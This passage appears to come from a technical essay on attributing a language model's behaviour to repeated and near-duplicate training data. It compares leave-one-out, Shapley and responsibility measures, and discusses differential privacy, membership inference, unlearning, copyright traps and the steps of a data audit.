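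| Copies needed | Leave-one-out | Degree of responsibility | Halving version | Shapley share | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

The agreement in the first row is therefore weak support for equal shares. The eleven voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6, not 1, so they are not portions of a whole. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) adds that Chockler and Halpern designed their measure for comparison across situations, while a Shapley-based value compares the participants within one situation.

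That paper also gives a case in which three participants have the same degree of responsibility, although their roles are not all the same. In terms of training data, suppose one document contains a whole text and two others contain half each, and the model can learn the text from the whole or from both halves. Each document becomes decisive once one other document is removed, so all three have a degree of 1/2. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for the whole text and 1/6 for each half, because they depend on how many combinations each document can complete.

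Halpern calls the degree of responsibility "admittedly a naive definition". He suggests refining it by, for example, counting how many different changes would make a cause decisive, instead of looking only for the smallest change. If every combination of the other copies counts once, this is the Banzhaf value. He cites some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original definition describes, and later evidence that they also consider how many changes would make a cause decisive.

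For graded outcomes, the degree of responsibility also depends on the cut-off for success. In the four-copy example, it is 1/4 when the cut-off is a completion rate of 0.5, 1/2 at 0.85, and 1 at 0.89. Each copy's Shapley share is a quarter of the group effect and needs no cut-off.

### The case for zero

It is still sensible to ask whether a record was needed, and zero is the correct answer when any one of ten copies would be enough for the model to learn the text. If the owner of one website asks a developer to retrain without its copy, the model will still know the text, so a score of zero is accurate. A positive score would wrongly imply that removing that copy makes a difference.

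Wright and Puppe reject "but for" as the general test of causation, but they describe a separate limit on legal liability for cases where the victim is no worse off because the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through other causes for which nobody is legally responsible. By analogy, an author might be no worse off because of one unlicensed copy if the corpus also held ninety-nine licensed ones. The limit would not apply if all hundred were unlicensed. Leave-one-out gives the copy a score of zero in both cases because it tests only whether the copy was needed, so it can't determine whether the limit applies.

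Some lawyers go further and deny that redundant conditions are causes. Friedrich Toepel suggests that if we looked closely enough at supposed cases of overdetermination, we might always find that one condition acted just before the others. Training on one example at a time would fit that description. Wright and Puppe answer that fires that merge before they reach the house reinforce each other, however closely anyone looks. Copies in the same batch also reinforce each other. Even copies in separate batches all contribute if the model learns only part of the text each time it sees a copy.

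Courts are divided too. Wright and Puppe cite *Burrage v. United States* (2014) as a case in which the US Supreme Court insisted on the "but for" test. That same year, in *Paroline v. United States*, the court found that one person's possession of images of a child's abuse was a cause of her suffering, although the harm came from knowing that a great many people had them. The court called the alternative tests a kind of legal fiction, but Wright and Puppe read the decision as relying on one anyway.

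A low score for common text is intended when the goal is to measure memorisation of rare records, as it was for Zhang and colleagues. If a thousand pages carry the same licence notice, a model that recites it reveals almost nothing about any one page.

This defence depends on the copies being independent sources. If ten websites repost one person's leaked phone number, no single page was needed for the model to learn it, but the model still reveals something private about that person. The relevant effect here is that of removing everything about the person, rather than a single record.

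The zeros also cannot be added up to find the effect of removing several copies. If the owners of all ten copies ask for removal, the developer can truthfully tell each of them that granting that one request would change nothing, but granting all ten would remove the text from what the model learns. Each zero assumes that the other nine copies stay, so it is a mistake to use it when they are removed too.

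### The case against equal shares

If each of n copies gets a Shapley share of 1/n, nobody is told that a heavily repeated text had no effect, but the share can't be used to determine whether a copy is dispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) illustrates this in a proof about two AI models that behave identically. Either model alone earns a score of 1, and using both still earns 1. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although an operator could switch off either one without lowering the score.

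You's own measure is the share of a model's behaviour that no weighted mixture of the other models could reproduce, so it gives zero to both copies. In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, even though the specialist was the hardest to replace.

The proof is about models, but two copies of a text are the same game if either is enough. It shows that a positive Shapley value is compatible with complete redundancy. The problem goes further, because two documents that are both indispensable can have exactly the same shares as two redundant copies:

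| Training example | Leave-one-out | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated page | 0 | 0 |
| One of two copies, either of which is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| One of two documents, both of which are needed | 1 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives a score of zero to both a redundant copy and an irrelevant page. Shapley separates those two, but its score alone can't distinguish a redundant copy from an indispensable document, so telling all three apart requires both scores. A full Shapley calculation covers every subset of the data, which is enough to detect redundancy, but averaging the results into one score loses that information.

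The other objection is that no experiment on a single copy produces the number 1/n. Retraining can measure the effect of the whole group, but the division by n comes from Shapley's axioms. The symmetry axiom is hard to dispute for identical copies, because exchanging two of them leaves the training set unchanged. However, a score of zero for every copy also satisfies symmetry. The efficiency axiom rules out the zeros by requiring the scores to add up to the total, and the two axioms together give each copy a 1/n share.

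The effects of removing individual examples need not add up to any particular total. When two documents are both needed, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the two measurements add up to twice the total, and both are correct. A data buyer dividing a fixed payment has a good reason to require that scores add up to the total (efficiency), but that reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to know what one copy did.

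Each Shapley share is an average of real effects, but most of those effects come from adding the example to training sets that nobody plans to use. When one copy is enough, the 1/n in Chockler and Halpern's measure has a more direct factual basis, because it means that the other n − 1 copies must be removed before this one matters.

### Predicting a removal or dividing a result

The answer depends on whether the score is meant to predict the effect of removing examples or to divide credit for a result. If it is a prediction, retraining can show it to be wrong. Suppose a training set has ten copies of an example, and any one of them is enough to produce an effect of size 1. Retraining without three copies changes nothing, so their leave-one-out scores correctly add up to 0, while their Shapley shares add up to 0.3. If all ten are removed, the Shapley shares give the correct total of 1.

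There is no comparable test for how credit is divided among the copies. Retraining can check the total, but its results would be the same whether a developer credited all ten websites equally or gave all the credit to the one that published the text first.

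## Auditing memorised and repeated data

An audit of repeated data usually begins when a website owner wants a page removed, a publisher asks whether a model learned an article from its site, or a developer wants to know whether leaked test questions have inflated a benchmark score. These requests call for different numbers, and for a heavily repeated text the largest can be more than 500 times the smallest.

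### A document with 50 copies

Suppose a training set contains 50 copies of a document, and the model's prediction on it follows the ridge regression curve with a = 0.2 and r₀ = 1. With k copies, the prediction has covered this much of the distance to its target:

g(k) − g(0) = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2k)

One copy closes 17% of the gap, and all 50 close 91%. The usual audit questions then have these answers:

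| Audit question | Quantity that answers it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Would granting one deletion request change the output? | Single-copy effect, g(50) − g(49) | 0.0017 |
| Would deleting one host's 25 copies change it? | g(50) − g(25) | 0.076 |
| Did the model learn the text from this copy group? | Group effect, g(50) − g(0) | 0.909 |
| How should the hosts split the credit? | Equal share of the group effect | 0.018 per copy |
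| Which copy came first in training, and what did it add? | Training log and trajectory credit | 0.167 for the first copy, 0.0017 for the last |
| Can someone extract the text? | Extraction test | Not determined by the other values |

The trajectory credits assume a single pass through the data in which each copy moves the prediction one step along the curve.

Deleting 25 of the 50 copies lowers the prediction only to 0.833, and lowering it to 0.5 takes 45 deletions. A host with 25 copies would get half of the credit, 0.455, although deleting its copies would lower the prediction by only 0.076.

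A training log alone shows which copy the model trained on first, and trajectory credit also measures how much the model improved at that point. Neither identifies the original page, because shuffling can put a repost ahead of its source.

Extraction needs a separate test. A model may predict a passage well but still fail an exact-match test by getting one word wrong. It may also complete a predictable passage from general knowledge, so extraction can succeed even when the group effect is close to zero.

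### Privacy guarantees for repeated records

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect a model, usually by adding noise during training. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. An outcome could be that the model outputs a particular phone number. Practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability, δ.

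Each copy counts as a separate record. Removing one copy can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, so removing n copies can change it by a factor of e^(nε). A guarantee of ε for one record therefore weakens to nε for n copies, which is the standard bound that Triantafillou and colleagues give for any group of n records.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) introduced VaultGemma, a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, as the most capable model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence. The guarantee weakens when a sequence is repeated. Suppose such a model would have a one-in-a-million chance of reciting a phone number if a certain sequence were not in its training data. If the sequence occurs once, the guarantee keeps the chance below about 7.4 in a million. With five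 copies, the limit is 2.2%. With seven or more, it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance.

These limits are worst cases, so they don't show that repeated text actually leaks from the model. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*) tested VaultGemma for such leaks. Its developers had found no memorisation in about a million samples spread uniformly over the training data, most of which probably occurred only once. Diwan and colleagues instead used 14,460 passages of 100 tokens that each occur at least five times in the Pile, and prompted the model with the first half of each. It completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt and 9.8% within five attempts.

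Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% on the first attempt. The privacy training therefore seems to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by about 30%, although part of the difference could be due to Gemma 2 2B's larger size. The copy counts are also uncertain because Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, and a passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur more or less often there.

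Deduplicating before training brings n back towards one and restores most of the differential privacy guarantee, but only for the copies that the search finds. Differential privacy counts a near-duplicate as a separate record, so any left in the data weaken the protection as exact copies do.

### Membership tests when similar text is present

A membership test uses a model's outputs to infer whether its training data included a particular record. One common design, LiRA, trains some reference models with the record and others without it, then checks which set the audited model resembles more closely on that record.

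Copies can make such a test wrong or inconclusive. Suppose a publisher owns one of the 50 copies, and the developer left that copy out but trained on the other 49. If the reference models were trained on none of those 49, their predictions are around 0.167 with the publisher's copy and 0 without it. The audited model's prediction is 0.907, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the publisher's copy was in the training data. The auditor can correct this by training every reference model on the other 49 copies, but then the predictions are around 0.909 with the publisher's copy and 0.907 without it, too close to tell apart.

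Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the first problem on news articles. They found 200 articles with near-duplicates in a news corpus and fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, randomly including or excluding each article. They set their test for whether an article was in the training data to flag only 1% of absent articles when the data contained no near-duplicates of them. When near-duplicates were present, the test flagged 99.7% of absent articles. Without near-duplicates, the test was about 62 times as likely to flag an included article as an absent one, but with them it was equally likely to flag either.

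Ordinary deduplication did not prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.8, measured by overlapping five-token sequences, and retrained. The less similar versions that remained still caused false positives for 92% to 99% of articles that were not in the training data, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. Paraphrases with almost no shared wording caused them for only 10%.

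The second problem was severe in image classification. The gap between classifiers trained with and without an image fell from 1.34 standard deviations to 0.10 when all of them were also trained on near-duplicates of that image, and to 0.04 when they were also trained on exact copies. This fits the steep drop in self-influence that Meeus and colleagues found for text.

Language models kept more of the contrast. For the news articles, the AUC (1.0 for a perfect test, 0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.87 without near-duplicates to 0.75 when all the models had trained on them. Liu and colleagues explain that each further exposure to an exact sequence can keep lowering the model's loss on it. But they had removed identical copies from this experiment, so the record always contained some wording that its near-duplicates lacked. If every model had trained on 49 exact copies, the remaining contrast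 would probably be much smaller.

The auditor also needs to find most of the related texts to build correct reference models. In one test with eight near-duplicates, the false positive rate was 70% when the reference models included one of them, 19% with two, and close to the intended 5% with four. Liu and colleagues recommend that an auditor who cannot rule out near-duplicates make no claim about the exact record. The auditor can still report whether the model was trained on the group, which their test detected with an AUC of 0.98 on the news articles.

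A simpler membership test checks whether the model's loss on a text is unusually low. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, compared this test with exact copy counts from OLMo-2's public training data. For sentences of 10 to 16 words from six novels, the AUC for a 1-billion-parameter model was 0.66 at 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 at 10 to 99 and 0.57 at 100 to 999. It reached 0.83 only for twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, where the effect of the copies is hard to separate from everything else that makes a line famous. The Hubble experiments detected inserted passages almost perfectly at 64 copies, so the weak results here are probably due in large part to the sentences being short.

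The choice of comparison text can also create a false signal. In over 90% of pairs, the OLMo-2 models gave the original sentence a lower loss than a version with one word changed. For ordinary sentences, the gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times. Nik Khah concludes that the lower loss reflected the original author's better choice of word, and that a test built on such pairs would measure fluency.

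### Deletion, untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for two goals. Untraining a set of examples means producing the model that would have resulted from training without them. Unlearning means producing the model that would have resulted from training without any examples of the same content or behaviour, including any the developer can't list.

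If the developer's list contains only one of the 50 copies, untraining should lower the model's prediction from 0.909 to 0.907, so leaving the model unchanged would be almost exactly right. Unlearning should lower the prediction to 0. The two goals require the same change only if the list contains all 50 copies.

Triantafillou and colleagues classify a person's request to delete their data as untraining. Untraining protects the person if each fact about them occurs in one place. If other websites have reposted the information, the developer also has to find those copies or use a method that generalises from the first page. Triantafillou and colleagues cite evidence that untraining methods fail badly when the developer has found only part of the data to remove.

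The two goals also need different tests. A membership test may find no sign of the deleted page, which is the right result for untraining, even though the model still recites the text. An extraction test is more informative if the goal was to stop the model from reciting it.

Deleting every exact copy of a sequence from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000 of these 50-token sequences. They then removed those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from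 scratch.

When only exact 50-token matches were removed, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. Removing any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences reduced this to about 1%, but deleted 31% of the training data. In a small random sample of the sequences that models could still complete after exact matching, every sequence had near-duplicates in the training data. The sequences that models could still complete under the five-token rule were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

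These are group effects measured by retraining and averaged over many texts. The original model completed all the sequences, so removing the exact matches lowered the completion rate by about 0.6, and applying the five-token rule lowered it by 0.99. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because one training run may memorise a sequence that another run on the same data does not. The gap between the two rules is too large to be chance, and it shows how much a group limited to exact matches can understate the effect of a repeated text.

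### How much a near-duplicate counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the contribution of near-duplicates on a scale of exact copies. They continued the training of four small language models on data that included synthetic 100-token texts, each accompanied by altered versions of itself. They then ran a membership test on the original text and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same result. Dividing by the number of versions gave the value of one altered version:

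| Alteration | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase written by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Paraphrases contributed more to memorisation when they shared more wording with the original, so the models seem to have memorised mainly the words and not the meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

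Suppose the training data contains the document's 50 exact copies and 100 versions with a tenth of the tokens replaced, each worth 0.6 of a copy. The altered versions add the equivalent of 60 copies and raise the prediction to 0.957. Deleting all 50 exact copies then lowers it to 0.923. The measured effect of removing the exact copies is 0.033, compared with 0.909 when there are no altered versions, because the altered versions replace them almost completely.

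It is realistic for some web text to have this many near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and scanned 5% of the corpus for altered versions. From this sample, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits in the whole corpus, and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing repeated strings of 50 tokens, a common further step, would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence within 20 edits. Sequences with far fewer exact copies may have proportionally fewer near-duplicates.

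### When removing one person's data affects another's

Overlapping text can make a model more likely to output something that occurred only once in its training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on Wikipedia text into which they inserted email addresses, each exactly once. At regular checkpoints, they gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. Some addresses were absent at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them but appeared at a later one.

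Across five runs, 177 addresses followed this pattern. For each, Borkar and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before the address appeared, removed later training text that contained the names in that address, and repeated that stretch of training. All but 10 were then no longer extractable. An address for a John McCarthy, for example, can therefore become extractable because the model later trains on other people's addresses that contain "john".

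The overlapping names clearly seem to matter, but a smaller experiment suggests that removing them caused only part of this drop. For four addresses, the researchers replaced the intervening training data with fresh data, without filtering out the names. On average, the addresses became extractable in only 36% of the trials. If these four are typical, nearly two-thirds of the 177 might have disappeared after any change of data, compared with the 94% (all but 10) that disappeared after the targeted removal.

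Deletion can also expose other people's information. When Borkar and colleagues deleted every extracted address and fine-tuned the original model again, the same prompts produced addresses that had not appeared before. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion. Retraining on unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so random variation between runs does not fully explain the effect. A developer who grants a deletion request therefore needs to test the new model for the deleted record and for other people's information.

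### Copyright claims and leaked test questions

A model that reproduces a long, unusual passage has almost certainly trained on some version of it, but for a copyright claim this is weak evidence that it trained on any particular copy. If a newspaper's article also appeared on 49 other sites, neither extraction nor a membership test can show that the developer took it from the newspaper. Liu, Liu and colleagues advise establishing the source from records, such as the training data itself, signed lists of sources or access logs.

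Publishers can create better evidence in advance by hiding invented sentences, called copyright traps, in their pages. Because a trap exists nowhere else, a model that has learned it must have trained on those pages or on reposts of them. Traps need many repetitions to work, but deduplication tends to remove exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore tested varied traps by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books that contained them. A membership test reached an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 with ten versions in which four of about 100 tokens were replaced, and 0.59 with a single copy. Small changes therefore weaken the test only slightly, and spreading them evenly through the trap prevents any two versions from sharing a string long enough for common filters to catch.

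The same property makes leaked test questions hard to exclude. Developers often check their training data for passages of a fixed length that also appear in a benchmark, such as 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 or eight tokens for Llama 3. An altered question can pass this filter and still teach the model the answer. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of a recent text of about 250 tokens. After training on versions in which random tokens had replaced about half of the text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word.

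They constructed these versions deliberately and found no comparable case in natural data. But a dishonest developer could use the method to raise a benchmark score while reporting no overlap between the benchmark and the training data.

To find out how much a leak inflated a score, the auditor needs to know how removing every version of the leaked questions from the training data would change accuracy, not how removing a single copy would.

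### An audit in order

The first step is to search the training data for copies and near-duplicates, because every later result depends on which texts are in the group. Suppose the search finds only 40 of the 50 copies. Removing those 40 leaves ten, and the prediction falls from 0.909 to 0.667. The measured group effect is 0.242 instead of 0.909, and dividing it by 40 gives each copy a share of 0.006, a third of the correct value.

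Exact search is fast even at pretraining scale. Nik Khah used infini-gram, a public index that returns the number of exact matches in the training data of OLMo-2 or Pythia in about 30 milliseconds. The count is a minimum because a different quotation mark or line break prevents a match. Searches for 140-word paragraphs typically returned zero, even for novels that are in the data many times, so searching for several short sentences works better. Nik Khah also began each batch with a sentence known to be in the data, because a failed query can look like a count of zero.

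Near-duplicate search takes much more computation than exact matching, which is why Shilov and colleagues scanned only a sample of SlimPajama. It can also miss translations, thorough rewordings and data from later training stages. The index for OLMo-2, for example, does not cover the last stage of pretraining. The auditor then has to work out how many times each match appeared in training, since the developer may have repeated some documents and dropped others. Outsiders can't do any of this if the developer keeps the training data private.

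Next, the auditor should test extraction directly to see whether there is a leak to explain. This takes only seconds of computing time for a single text. The test should include several attempts per prompt, since five attempts raised VaultGemma's extraction rate by more than a quarter. It should also include different prompts, since some may succeed where the text's original beginning fails. Running the same prompts through a model that never trained on the text helps to rule out guessing. A negative result doesn't show that the model learned nothing, and it applies only to the version tested. The email experiments suggest repeating the test after any further fine-tuning.

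The third step is to estimate the group effect, most reliably by retraining without the whole group. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, as assumed earlier, one run with the group and one without are enough to detect this effect, whereas detecting the effect of a single copy would take about 7,000 runs with the copy and 7,000 without. The main risk is that near-duplicates remain in the data and hide the effect.

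Full retraining is feasible for models with a few billion parameters, and one run can support many audits. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combined several experiments in one pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, including one that removed all exact occurrences of 1,000 memorised sequences. An auditor could similarly split the copy groups under investigation into two random halves and train two models, each with a different half removed. Comparing the two models would give an estimate of each group's effect, if the groups do not overlap much.

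Retraining the largest models to answer a single complaint is disproportionate. A smaller model trained on the same data can substitute, but it will probably underestimate the effect because larger models memorise more. Influence functions can handle models with tens of billions of parameters, as in LoRIF, but in the ridge example the scores of the 50 copies add up to only an eleventh of the group effect. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested their group corrections on duplicates, so any estimate for a very large model remains rough.

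The auditor divides the credit last, and only if the group effect is clearly above zero. Giving exact copies equal shares requires no further training. Near-duplicates should receive less if the model learned less from them, and the values that Shilov and colleagues measured could serve as approximate weights. The auditor also has to decide whether to divide the credit among copies, websites or owners, and whether the original publisher should receive more than those who reposted the text. Evidence for that last decision has to come from publication dates and licences.
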